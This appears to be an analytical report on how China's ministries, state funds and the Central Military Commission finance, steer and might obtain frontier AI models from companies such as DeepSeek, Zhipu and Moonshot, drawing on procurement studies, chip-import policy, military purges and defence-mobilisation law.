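China's industry ministry (MIIT) and Ministry of Finance guide the national AI fund, which began in January 2025, according to *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (Cao, 2025). All of its 60 billion yuan came from the third phase of the "Big Fund", a state semiconductor investor (Zhang, 2025). The Big Fund's backers include the finance ministry and six large state banks, so the AI fund's capital comes entirely from the civilian side of the state.

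Less is public about where the money has gone. On 19 October 2026 an MIIT official said the fund had invested in a batch of high-quality projects but did not name the recipients or give the sums, according to 战投观察's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026). Company registrations show some of the recipients. National Business Daily's *国家人工智能产业基金入股艾捷科芯* (2026) reports that in July the fund became a shareholder in a small Beijing chip designer founded in 2023.

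Its best-known investment is in DeepSeek, which raised more than 50 billion yuan in June 2026. The state fund put in 1 billion yuan, Tencent 10 billion, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, 20 billion, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026). The fund received about 0.28% of the company.

The larger national venture capital guidance fund is even less suited to directing a frontier laboratory. The NDRC and the finance ministry launched it in December 2025 with 100 billion yuan of central money and hope to raise the total to 1 trillion with money from others, according to Caixin Global's *China Launches $14 Billion State Fund to Back Strategic Tech Industries* (2025). Its three regional funds are to invest in more than 600 smaller funds. At least 70% of the money must go to early-stage companies, chosen by professional managers,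 in fields from biomedicine to quantum technology, according to Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025). This arrangement gives officials little say over DeepSeek, though it might help to produce a similar company in the future.

### Who holds the votes?

WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) traced the owners of five leading start-ups through Chinese company filings in August 2026. Liang held 81.6% of DeepSeek's Chinese operating company, and Yang Zhilin held 51.8% of Moonshot's. The founder of MiniMax, which is listed in Hong Kong, owned less than a quarter of its shares but controlled the company through shares with extra votes. Eight shareholders acting together held 30.2% of Zhipu. StepFun's shareholder register was being restructured, after Shanghai state investors had joined its January funding round.

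Tencent had invested in all five start-ups and Alibaba in three, so both platforms own parts of their competitors. State bodies also held stakes, though these were not always visible. Moonshot's register listed thirteen direct shareholders, none of them a government body. When WireScreen traced the investors behind the funds on that register, it found eighteen government bodies, from the national pension fund to a district office, with a combined 18.1%. This stake is hard to use because it is so divided. The pension fund and the Shenzhen finance bureau would have to act together, through fund managers who also have duties to other investors, and Yang could still outvote them.

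DeepSeek is the opposite case, because the state's share is tiny but carries a vote. The other investors in the June round had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, with no voting rights and a five-year ban on selling. Only the national AI fund was exempt, according to Reuters' *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure*, which relays a report by The Information, a technology news site. A 0.28% vote can't block anything Liang wants. But the state is now a direct shareholder with a reason to attend meetings and ask questions, and unpublished terms could give it more power. DeepSeek has since raised another $15.9 billion, according to Sacra, so these percentages may have changed.

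Some platforms have another type of state shareholder, which holds what officials call "special management shares" and the foreign press calls golden shares. A state-backed investor buys about 1% of a subsidiary and gets far more rights than a 1% stake normally carries. In 2021 an investor linked to the CAC bought 1% of Beijing ByteDance Technology, an important domestic subsidiary, and gained one of its three board seats. A similar investor took 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary in 2023. A director appointed this way can learn of plans early and object to them. But both subsidiaries are involved in news and entertainment, in keeping with the CAC's work on content. A board seat there gives no obvious claim to model weights held elsewhere in the group.

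The Party organisations inside private firms are even weaker, at least on paper. A Party secretary in a private laboratory can pass on instructions and report on how the founder responds, but can't run the business. Few AI founders seem to be Party members. WireScreen's report includes a February 2025 roster of 52 leaders of Chinese AI, of whom seven were Party members. One of the seven was a chief executive, and the others were officials and laboratory directors.

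Legally, the founders decide what the start-ups train. Their votes would protect them much better from other investors than from the government, whose civilian agencies can already use permits, exit controls and export rules.

### Four steering bodies

The NDRC has the broadest reach of the four main bodies that steer AI development. It drafts national economic plans, guides the location of data centres, supervises the National Data Administration and coordinates the "AI Plus" programme to spread AI through the economy. In January 2025 the NDRC, the data administration and MIIT issued guidelines for a national data infrastructure. Officials expected the programme to attract roughly 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years, according to Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026). Bloomberg later reported that Chinese companies would supply at least 80% of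 the chips.

Two trillion yuan works out to about $60 billion a year, and not all of it is government money. Trivium, a consultancy, calls the sum "peanuts" compared with American spending. The NDRC is also involved in the venture fund through the director of one of its research centres, who is president of the company that runs the fund, according to China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025). The NDRC's strongest power is to block deals and projects. It stopped Meta's purchase of Manus, and it can delay a large investment project by withholding approval.

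MIIT works closer to the companies. It oversees the national AI fund, develops technical standards and licenses data-centre operators. It has also set up 11 pilot zones for AI with provincial governments, according to BCCCI's *China sets up 60b yuan national AI fund to accelerate tech innovation*. Standards can determine which chips and software work together, so MIIT can influence how laboratories build models without giving them orders. It could refuse to license a new data centre, but its publicly known powers do not let it choose what happens inside an approved one.

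In the 2023 reorganisation, the Party moved the science ministry's (MOST's) work on high-tech industry to MIIT and other duties to the ministries for agriculture, health and labour. MOST also gave up the day-to-day management of research grants. It kept responsibility for research strategy and major national projects, so it still influences the universities and state laboratories that train many of the engineers. It also coordinates policy on financing technology with the central bank and six other departments, according to Xinhua's *China ramps up financial support for tech innovation* (2026). A company like ByteDance, which uses its own money, needs MOST much less.

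The Central Science and Technology Commission, created in the same reorganisation, is potentially the most important of the four. Under the 2023 plan, it decides on the country's strategic research tasks and major projects, and how to deploy the national laboratories. The plan also gave it the job of coordinating military-civil fusion in science and technology, which means sharing people and inventions between the civilian economy and the armed forces. None of the other three has a remit that extends so clearly into the military chain. If the leadership wanted a single national AI project with civilian and military members, this commission could design it.

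Outsiders can't tell whether it has begun, because the commission publishes almost nothing about its work, relies on MOST for staff, and would have any money come through ministries. None of the four bodies is known to have told a private company what frontier model to train.

### Nvidia's H200

Chinese officials have intervened more directly over chips, as the long argument about Nvidia's H200 shows. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell this powerful chip, which Washington had previously kept from China, to approved Chinese customers. Chinese companies badly wanted it, but their government had to weigh that demand against its plan to build a domestic chip industry, which needs the same companies as customers.

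Officials first considered options such as capping each company's Nvidia purchases in proportion to its purchases of Chinese chips, or banning the H200 from sensitive sectors such as finance and energy, Tom's Hardware reported. They planned to pass on the decision through "window guidance", informal instructions that need no published rule.

In the first week of January 2026, Beijing asked some technology companies to halt their orders of Nvidia's H200 chip, according to Reuters' *China Asks Tech Firms to Stop Buying Nvidia H200 AI Chips* (2026). Days later, officials told companies to buy the chip only when "necessary" and said they would approve purchases only in special cases, such as university laboratories, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly limits Nvidia H200 purchases to special cases* (2026). By mid-January, the government was drafting rules on how many advanced foreign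 chips companies could buy in total, and customs directives had in effect stopped deliveries, according to Çelebi's *China drafts rules to restrict Nvidia H200 AI chip acquisitions* (2026).

Later that month, the Chinese government changed course and agreed to import several hundred thousand H200s, with the first going to three internet companies. The United States later cleared about ten Chinese buyers. The buyers pulled back after new guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. In May, TrendForce, citing Reuters, described growing pressure within Beijing to block the purchases or review them more strictly.

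Press accounts of the episode name only one agency, customs, and otherwise refer to "regulators" or "Beijing". The year before, the CAC had openly summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in an earlier chip, the H20, and then reportedly told companies to stop buying another model. The NDRC and MIIT were probably involved in the H200 decision, because their job is to settle trade-offs like this one, between a shortage now and a stronger chip industry later. None of the accounts mention the military.

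Guidance on chips affects AI development much earlier than the CAC's filing system does, because even a laboratory that never releases its model needs chips to train it. The government has also changed what companies buy. ByteDance raised its 2026 investment budget by at least a quarter and gave domestic chips a larger share, partly to heed Beijing's call, according to *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026). The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance quietly bought tens of thousands of processors from Iluvatar, a small Shanghai chipmaker.

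Chip quotas are a crude way to steer AI, though. Officials can use them to slow every laboratory down or favour one over another, but not to decide what a laboratory does with its chips. The reversals also suggest that officials disagreed, or that nobody had the authority to end the argument quickly.

### What do the leaders want from AI?

A government that sees AI mainly as a tool for factories and hospitals has good reason to leave its development to companies and civilian ministries. It would have more reason to take direct control if it expected AI to become more capable than any person. Analysts disagree about which view China's leaders hold.

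Most of the official record suggests that China wants AI used widely across the economy. At a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for self-reliance in chips and basic software and a strong focus on applications. In August 2025 the State Council set targets for its AI Plus programme, which aims for new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The programme covers manufacturing, healthcare, transport and public administration, among other fields.

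In its October 2025 proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, the Party called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in a list of technologies that included chips, machine tools and basic software, but not AI. It did call for advances in AI theory and a better supply of computing power, but its stated goal was to lead in AI's industrial applications. It also promoted "embodied" AI, meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Gul similarly contrasts an American pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI) with a Chinese interest in practical uses.

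Other evidence suggests that China is pursuing general AI. In April 2023 the Politburo said China should attach importance to developing it, and the city of Beijing issued a policy to promote it the following month. William Hannas and other researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology have argued that China is seriously pursuing AGI, partly by routes that Western observers overlook, such as embodied systems that learn from the physical world. On their reading, the robots in the five-year plan could be a path to general intelligence as well as a product for factories.

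The state, through its national AI fund, has also bought a stake in DeepSeek, which openly seeks AGI. According to Fortune (2026), Liang told investors in at least one meeting that DeepSeek would pursue AGI while continuing to publish open models, and the company's managers put research ahead of quick profits.

Part of the disagreement comes from translation. The Chinese phrase for "general AI" can mean a machine that equals or surpasses people at nearly everything, but officials also use it for any general-purpose model, including an ordinary chatbot. The 2023 statement came five months after ChatGPT appeared, and the broader meaning fits it at least as well. Liang's meaning is clearer, but he runs a company and does not speak for the Politburo.

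Spending and chip policy are better evidence of whether China's leaders are rushing to build superhuman AI than the words they use. Leaders in a hurry would hardly have turned away H200s while their best laboratories were short of chips, or put only 1 billion yuan into DeepSeek. They would probably have gathered chips and engineers in one or two places, but these are still spread across dozens of companies. The H200 decisions could also mean that the leaders expect a long contest, in which independence from American suppliers is worth a year of slower progress, but that would not explain the small investment.

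The travel controls on engineers and the July talks about keeping top models at home show that officials already regard frontier AI as strategic. Still, the evidence up to late 2026 suggests that China's leaders want AI used widely first, and are content to let companies pursue AGI with mostly private money. They could change their minds much faster than they could rewrite a five-year plan. The first sign of a change might well be an order to Alibaba, Tencent or ByteDance to hand over computing power to a laboratory the government chooses.

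## What AI does the Central Military Commission control?

Nobody has publicly identified a laboratory under the CMC that has built a frontier model. The commission has its own research institutes, a large purchasing operation and thousands of small AI projects, and military units want to run copies of commercial models such as DeepSeek on their own networks. Most of the AI the commission controls is specialised or adapted from somebody else's model.

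### Who does what

The CMC works through fifteen departments, commissions and offices, which Xi set up in a 2016 reorganisation. The Equipment Development Department plans weapons and equipment for the whole military and writes the rules for buying them, while the army, navy and other services make many of the purchases. If the navy wanted software to pick out submarines in sonar recordings, a naval office would probably buy it under the department's rules. The department runs a website, opened in 2015, where units can advertise for suppliers.

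The CMC's Science and Technology Commission advises on new technology and funds research that may take years to produce a weapon. It is separate from the Party's similarly named Central Science and Technology Commission. People often compare it to DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funded the early internet, and like DARPA it mostly pays others to do the work. It would be a natural sponsor for a military frontier model, but it would have to find someone able to build one.

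The Joint Staff Department plans operations, helps run the joint command system and has an intelligence bureau, so it would have obvious uses for AI that sorts intelligence or compares battle plans.

Two research institutions directly under the CMC matter most for AI. The Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing is best known for military doctrine, but since 2017 it has also had laboratories, including centres for AI and unmanned systems. The National University of Defense Technology in Changsha trains officers and engineers, and it built the Tianhe supercomputers, two of which were each the world's fastest for a time. The military therefore has people who know how to build very large computers, although the Tianhe machines were designed mainly for scientific simulation.

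On 19 April 2024 Xi dissolved the Strategic Support Force, which had combined space, cyber and electronic warfare since the end of 2015. Three new forces directly under the CMC took over its work. The Information Support Force runs the networks that carry the military's data. The Cyberspace Force defends Chinese networks and attacks foreign ones, and the Aerospace Force operates military satellites.

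Little is public about how these forces use AI, but their work suggests likely uses, such as finding ships in satellite images or flaws in an enemy's software. The Information Support Force may matter most in determining who possesses a model. If the whole military shared one, it would probably run on networks that this force manages, so the force's technicians would be close to the weights regardless of who had officially ordered the system.

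Much of the industry that supplies these bodies is on the civilian side of the state. China Electronics Technology Group (CETC), a large maker of military electronics, belongs to the central government, as do the main state aerospace, shipbuilding and arms companies. MIIT oversees the "Seven Sons of National Defence", seven universities that do a lot of military research. The CMC can decide what it wants from these organisations, but formally it is a customer and does not own them.

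### Counting the contracts

The best public evidence on what the military buys comes from its own contract notices. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected 2,857 notices announcing the winners of AI-related PLA contracts in 2023 and 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and language models, and checked a sample by hand. They defined AI broadly, including drones, logistics software, virtual-reality trainers and factory robots as well as language models.

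In all, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. The researchers sorted the 338 that won two or more into state-owned companies, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning firms that do not describe themselves as state-owned. Nontraditional vendors made up 243 of the 338 and won 764 contracts, more than either other group.

The PLA clearly buys from a wider range of suppliers than it used to, but its old partners still get most of the money. State-owned companies won larger contracts, averaging about $747,000, more than four times the average for the other groups. Their contracts totalled $242.9 million, compared with $100.8 million for the nontraditional vendors. CETC won 90 contracts, the most of any state-owned company. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a civilian research organisation, won 92 through its many institutes. Only one nontraditional vendor, the speech-recognition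 firm iFlytek Digital, won as many as 20.

Most of the private firms are small, and two-thirds were founded after 2010. One, Sichuan Tengden, sold the PLA's Rocket Force a complete combat drone, a kind of order that has usually gone to state companies. Civilian universities also win contracts. Tsinghua University in Beijing won seven, including one for software that generates false targets for drones.

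The sums in these notices are too small to pay for training a series of frontier models. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totaled $535.5 million over two years, an average of about $256,000 per contract. Tencent's capital investment in the third quarter of 2026 alone was about twenty times the two-year total.

The sample may be missing the important contracts, though. The researchers could not see classified purchases, and they warned that their sample does not represent everything the PLA buys. If the military had paid for a frontier training run, it is very unlikely that it would have announced the winning bidder on a public website. So although the notices are good evidence about the PLA's ordinary AI purchases, they only weakly suggest that it has no secret project.

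### What the military asks for

Lists of contract winners show who supplies the PLA, but little about what it wants. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 requests for proposals from the same two years, focusing on command, intelligence, cyber operations and surveillance. They translated the requests with a language model and read a large share of the relevant ones themselves. They did not count requests by type because many were too vague to classify.

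The requests varied widely. One unit wanted a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others wanted software to predict political events from news and social media, to make or detect deepfakes, or to find American ships and submarines. At least one wanted a language model to monitor the internet for signs of a new epidemic.

Probasco and colleagues think the PLA is especially interested in decision-support systems partly because it does not fully trust its officers' judgement. A commander who relies on such a system because their own judgement is weak may also be less able to notice when the system is wrong.

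Most requests had small budgets, and many gave suppliers only three to six months. None was for a major weapons system. The military seems to have been trying many things at once and expecting some to fail. A request also doesn't prove that the military got what it asked for, and the researchers could not tell which projects produced something that worked or whether any unit still uses it.

The sample is also biased. Probasco and colleagues suggest that the PLA publishes such detailed requests partly to attract firms from outside the traditional defence industry. Trusted suppliers can receive secret requests directly. Both CSET studies therefore probably overstate how important private companies are to the PLA, at least for its most sensitive work.

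### DeepSeek on a military network

The PLA turned to commercial language models quickly. In October 2024 a procurement notice called for GLM, a family of models from the Beijing company Zhipu, to run on a military office network where staff could adapt them. Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), which covers an investigation by two US House committees, describes the notice. DeepSeek became widely known a few months later, and military units soon began asking for it by name.

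McFaul and Bresnick give several examples in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber range, a practice network for hackers, that would work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". That August another unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate documents, answer questions, analyse flight paths and compare images. Other requests were for DeepSeek systems to command groups of unmanned vehicles or to support propaganda and "psychological attack".

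Beyond DeepSeek, the military has explored using Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models on isolated networks to write software and run AI agents, according to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). Some uses are mundane, such as drafting medical records.

The PLA is divided over DeepSeek. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* describes military experts who want to build DeepSeek into the whole chain from sensors to commanders, but also notes that some powerful institutions remain sceptical. The House committees did not identify a live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

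DeepSeek can cut off a customer who uses its model over the internet, but it may never learn that a PLA unit has downloaded the weights onto an isolated network. The military holds and guards that copy, decides how to use it, and did not need anyone's permission to obtain it.

This makes it harder to judge how far the companies are involved. A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to Chinese military and intelligence operations, as the Taipei Times (2025) reported. DeepSeek may well have done so, but the procurement notices can't prove it, because any contractor could download its models for free and install them.

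The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China allege, in an annex titled "Zhipu and the PLA Cyberspace Force", that people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had only "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and the company, and they did not know what the visitors discussed. Both chairmen also want tighter limits on Chinese models in America, so they had a reason to stress the connection. Still, visits like these are roughly what outsiders would expect to see if military hackers were getting early access to a frontier model.

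### Adapting a model and building one

Building a frontier model starts with pretraining, in which thousands of chips run for weeks or months while the model learns from huge amounts of text, code and images. Further training then teaches it to reason, use tools and follow instructions. Adapting a model means starting with one that somebody else has already paid to train. The simplest method is to connect the model to a collection of documents it can search. Engineers can also fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of specialised examples.

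In a 2024 paper, researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences and other institutions described a model called ChatBIT. They made it by fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, which the American company Meta had published, on about 100,000 records of military dialogue, and a capable university department could have done the same work.

Another method is distillation, in which engineers train a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found military researchers doing this with models from OpenAI and Anthropic (*Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems*, 2026). The resulting models are small and specialised, and can run locally without vast computing resources. This makes them suitable for a ship or a field headquarters, where a connection to a distant data centre might fail.

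The military also has more ambitious ideas. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* reports that in December 2024 a state-owned defence research institute applied for a patent on training a military language model with intercepted signals, satellite images and reports from human sources. The aim was to improve its performance in every phase of intelligence work. Even this was a proposal to specialise a model, and a patent application doesn't show that anyone built it.

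Adapting a model for military use can produce useful weapons. A modest model with access to secret sonar data might find submarines better than the best chatbot. But an adapted model depends on the general ability of the model it is built on, and a few thousand military examples won't make last year's open model as capable as this year's frontier models.

The PLA therefore depends on companies to keep publishing good models, and they would be unlikely to publish a strategically decisive one. The military would then have to train its own or get the weights from the developer, by agreement or compulsion.

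### Could the PLA train its own?

Chips are the most visible obstacle. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared signatures with mid-sized versions of DeepSeek and Qwen, according to McFaul and Bresnick. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Sixteen H100s would need about twenty years to do the same computation, and V3 is no longer near the frontier.

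That was one laboratory's order for one project, so it doesn't show the PLA's total. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American hardware between 2023 and 2026. In one from July 2024, a unit sought to rent 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer and required the supplier to have Nvidia chips. Renting suggests that the unit couldn't get enough computing power from the military's own machines, at least not quickly.

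How much the PLA relies on American chips is disputed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the Chinese military "simply can't rely" on them because of security concerns, and many PLA requests do specify Chinese technology. But the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, concluded in November 2026 that the military was seeking Nvidia chips for AI-enabled weapons while Chinese processors lagged behind, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). The requests show that some units disagree with Huang, but not how many chips arrived or when. Reuters could not determine whether PLA bodies had stockpiled their chips before the American export controls began, The Jerusalem Post reported.

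The PLA could have a secret cluster. No public source accounts for all of China's smuggled chips, and a tenth of ChinaTalk's estimate would be more than enough for a serious training run. DeepSeek used only about 2,000 chips for V3. The PLA also has the engineers who built the Tianhe machines, so it could probably build such a cluster if it had the hardware.

The military may find skilled staff harder to get than chips. Training a frontier model involves many small decisions about data, software and what to do when a run goes wrong, and people learn to make them mostly through experience. In China, people with that experience work mainly at companies, which is presumably why officials restricted the travel of engineers at DeepSeek and Alibaba. The National University of Defense Technology can teach the theory, but it is less clear that a military institute could attract people who might otherwise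 work for DeepSeek, or give them the freedom to publish that many researchers want.

The PLA's data gives it more of an advantage in adapting a general model than in building one. The PLA has data that no company can match, such as radar and sonar recordings and the results of exercises, but a general model learns mostly from text and code, which the companies have in abundance. The PLA also has little recent combat data of its own, because it has not fought a major war since 1979.

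Chinese military writers are less confident than the official slogans about "intelligentised warfare" might suggest. In an earlier CSET review of dozens of Chinese-language journal articles, Bresnick found defence experts complaining about the quality of military data, the difficulty of testing AI systems, and weaknesses in sensors and networks. Probasco and colleagues also note that Chinese scholars often write about the difficulty of securing networks in peace or war. These writers may exaggerate a little, since describing weaknesses can help justify requests for funding. But their complaints fit the procurement evidence, which shows units putting much effort into collecting data and connecting systems that don't yet work together.

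McFaul and Bresnick conclude that, to their knowledge, China's commercial laboratories build its most capable models, not the government. The military very probably doesn't build them either. The PLA could likely train a respectable general model if it made this a priority, perhaps a year or two behind the best Chinese companies' models. To reach the frontier and stay there, it would need many of the companies' engineers and a steady supply of chips, which it would have to persuade or order others to give up.

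### From seven members to two

A project of that size would also need leadership, and the CMC has lost most of the seven members it had in the spring of 2023.

| Member | Position in spring 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Chairman | Remains chairman |
| Zhang Youxia | Vice-chairman | Came under investigation in January 2026, lost his seat in August, and was expelled from the Party that autumn |
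| He Weidong | Vice-chairman | Disappeared from public view in March 2025 and was expelled in October |
| Li Shangfu | Defence minister | Lost his posts in October 2023 and was expelled in June 2024 |
| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the Joint Staff Department | Came under investigation in January 2026 and was expelled that autumn |
| Miao Hua | Head of the Political Work Department | Suspended in November 2024, lost his seat in June 2025 and was expelled in October |
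| Zhang Shengmin | Head of military discipline inspection | Became vice-chairman in October 2025 |

Apart from Xi, the commission's only remaining member is General Zhang Shengmin, whose job has been to investigate officers. He joined the Politburo in October 2026, ABC News reported, and still has a role in military discipline. None of the members who ran operations, personnel or equipment is left.

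Official investigators found that Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli had formed cliques, been disloyal to the Party and taken huge bribes for helping others win promotion, according to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026). The statement gave no evidence, and outsiders can't check its claims. Analysts generally see the purges as an attempt both to reform the military and to secure its loyalty to Xi, according to OPB's *China’s top general under investigation in latest military purge* (2026).

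The removals most damaging to AI may be those connected with equipment. Li Shangfu ran the Equipment Development Department from 2017 to 2022, and Zhang Youxia ran it before him. In July 2023 the department publicly asked for tips about corrupt procurement going back to October 2017, shortly after Li took over. That December a national advisory body removed three senior figures from state aerospace and arms companies. An official now deciding whether to approve a large and unusual purchase of chips would know what had happened to many of those who approved the last generation of equipment, and might think it safest to wait.

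The damage goes well below the commission. Lianhe Zaobao's *PLA units pledge to root out toxic influences and entrenched problems* (2026) reported that the Central Committee confirmed the expulsion of 16 military figures at its October 2026 meeting. CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported that observers in August thought acting or unconfirmed officers filled many senior posts. RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, argued that the January announcements raised serious questions about the military's cohesion and were likely to breed mistrust and anxiety. People who distrust one another can still follow orders, but they may be less willing to report failures early, which a large technical project needs them to do.

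Xi may have become a bottleneck. He still has to approve weapons research and major spending, but he now has only one deputy to help him, down from two deputies and four other members. The Institute for the Study of War's *Xi Jinping's Military Purges Leave Him Increasingly Powerful but Isolated* argues that the commission now carries out his will instead of serving as a forum for major decisions, and that he risks surrounding himself with sycophants. He might therefore not be told if a military laboratory's training run were failing.

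The official view is that the purges made the military stronger. Xinhua's announcement described it as purer, more cohesive and more effective in combat. The military's newspaper argued that the expulsions had removed a political danger, according to The New Indian Express' *Expulsion of top PLA generals eliminated political danger, says Chinese military mouthpiece* (2026). These claims come from the people who carried out the purge, but they aren't absurd. If generals were selling promotions and taking bribes, removing them could eventually lead to better officers and equipment. Also, no one left on the commission has an independent following that could obstruct Xi.

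The purchasing record somewhat supports the view that the PLA kept working. From May to December 2024, after Li's fall, the PLA published 1,249 AI-related contract notices, a fifth more than in the same months of 2023. But these were small contracts that probably never reached the commission's members, and the count ended before the Party expelled He, Miao, Zhang and Liu. Procurement officers can buy translation software during a purge, but setting up a laboratory with tens of thousands of chips and several hundred of the country's best engineers would be much harder.

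The CMC's obedience to Xi would help it take custody of an AI model more than it would help it build one. If Xi ordered the CMC to take custody of a finished model, its officers would now be very unlikely to refuse, and they are well able to guard a data center. If he ordered them to build a better model than DeepSeek's, they would be just as unlikely to refuse, and fewer of them might dare to explain why it couldn't be done.

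## How could the military obtain a civilian AI system?

No published Chinese law lets the Central Military Commission (CMC) directly order a private company to hand over an AI model in peacetime. The military can download what a company publishes and buy what it agrees to sell. To get anything more, it needs civilian officials to assign the company to military work or a local government to take the property on its behalf. The table lists the routes from least to most coercive.

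| Route | Who must agree | Law or policy | What the army gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading open weights | Nobody, once the developer has published them | The developer's licence | A copy of a public model |
| Buying a service | The company | Military procurement rules | Answers, for as long as the contract lasts |
| Joint research | The company or university | A research agreement | Methods, code and know-how |
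| Classified contract | The company, and the officials who clear it for secret work | Procurement and secrecy rules | Possibly the weights, adapted to military needs |
| Assignment through military-civil fusion | Party and government officials, with a company that can object only at some cost | Party policy | Whatever the project's plan specifies |
| Requisition | The national legislature's Standing Committee (in an emergency, the State Council and the CMC), then a local government | The defence and mobilisation laws | Buildings, machines and labour, and arguably weights |

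### Routes that need a willing company

A licence does little to prevent military use of a model once its weights are public. Meta's terms for Llama forbade military use, but researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences still used the model to build ChatBIT. A Chinese developer with a similar clause could in theory sue a military institute that broke it, but it is hard to imagine one trying.

If a military unit pays to use a company's AI system over the internet, the company can see the unit's questions. Few officers would send a list of targets to a commercial data centre, so this route suits translation and office work. Through joint research, an officer who spends a year in a company's laboratory may learn how to fix a failing training run, a skill that doesn't come with a downloaded model. But the company decides what the officer sees, and the knowledge goes out of date quickly.

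A classified contract can go much further, because the two sides can agree on almost anything, including delivery of the weights and the training code. Under Article 38 of the National People's Congress' defence law, a contractor must keep defence secrets and deliver on time. It normally also needs a secrecy qualification, for which officials examine its premises, staff and ownership. Limits on foreign investment make it harder for Alibaba and Tencent to qualify, because their listed parent companies are in the Cayman Islands, though a domestic subsidiary could apply. A company can still turn the contract down. Article 38 also calls for fair competition in military procurement and a larger role for the market, which doesn't suggest that companies can be forced to sign.

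### Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law

People who think a Chinese company can't refuse usually cite Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law. It requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. The law covers military as well as civilian intelligence bodies, so an intelligence office under the CMC could cite it to a laboratory.

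American officials have often interpreted the article as imposing a duty to hand over anything an agency asks for. Huawei, which faced this argument over its telecoms equipment, denied that the law could force it to install back doors. The article sets no limit on the kind of help an agency may request, which favours the American reading. But helping with an intelligence operation is not obviously the same as permanently giving the armed forces a company's main asset. Article 17, which covers taking property, lists vehicles, communications equipment, sites and buildings, but not software.

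An intelligence unit could plausibly use Article 7 to get access to a model, or even to copy one secretly, but the article would be a poor basis for putting a whole laboratory under military command.

### What became of the fusion commission

In January 2017 the Politburo created a Party commission to run military-civil fusion, the sharing of technology and people between civilian industry and the armed forces. Xi chaired this Central Commission for Military-Civil Fusion Development, and its members came from both the civilian leadership and the CMC. State media reported on its meetings in 2017 and 2018 but have said little about the commission since. Officials began to avoid the phrase "military-civil fusion" in public, as the United States cited it to justify export controls and visa bans.

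The policy continues under a new name. Hoffman's *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* describes its current form as the "Integrated National Strategic System and Capabilities", a single agenda for economic development and defence. Article 4 of the new National Defence Mobilisation Law includes this label (full text in *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026), on 党建网, a website of the Party's propaganda department). The label was not in the corresponding article of the legislature's April 2026 draft.

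The commission's own position is less clear. In 2023 it lost its science and technology work, the part most relevant to AI, to the Central Science and Technology Commission. The Party has not announced abolishing the older commission, but an official who wanted to assign an AI company to military work would now probably start with the newer one.

Neither commission can sign a contract or seize a server, so they would have to agree on a plan with the CMC and leave ministries to carry it out through funding, chip approvals and licences. A founder could object, but to officials who influence whether the company can buy chips. Assignment could be quick if the ministries and the army agreed on the plan. If they didn't, the company could wait until they resolved the dispute.

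The military has a peacetime tool with a firmer legal basis, a catalogue of construction projects and products closely related to defence. Under Article 27 of the April draft, the National Development and Reform Commission and departments of the CMC draw up the catalogue. The military states its requirements for each item, and civilian officials must consult it before they approve a project. *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026), a briefing from Datenna, which sells data on Chinese firms, describes the matching provision in the final law. If officials put large data centres in the catalogue, the military could ask for a secure wing or a link to its own network before construction began.

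### Does fusion give the army whatever it wants?

Hoffman argues that AI developers in China are directly accountable to wartime planning, and that the law treats a model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 as an asset the state can mobilise. A stronger version of this view, common in Washington, is that military-civil fusion has erased the distinction between companies and the army, so it hardly matters which of them has a model today.

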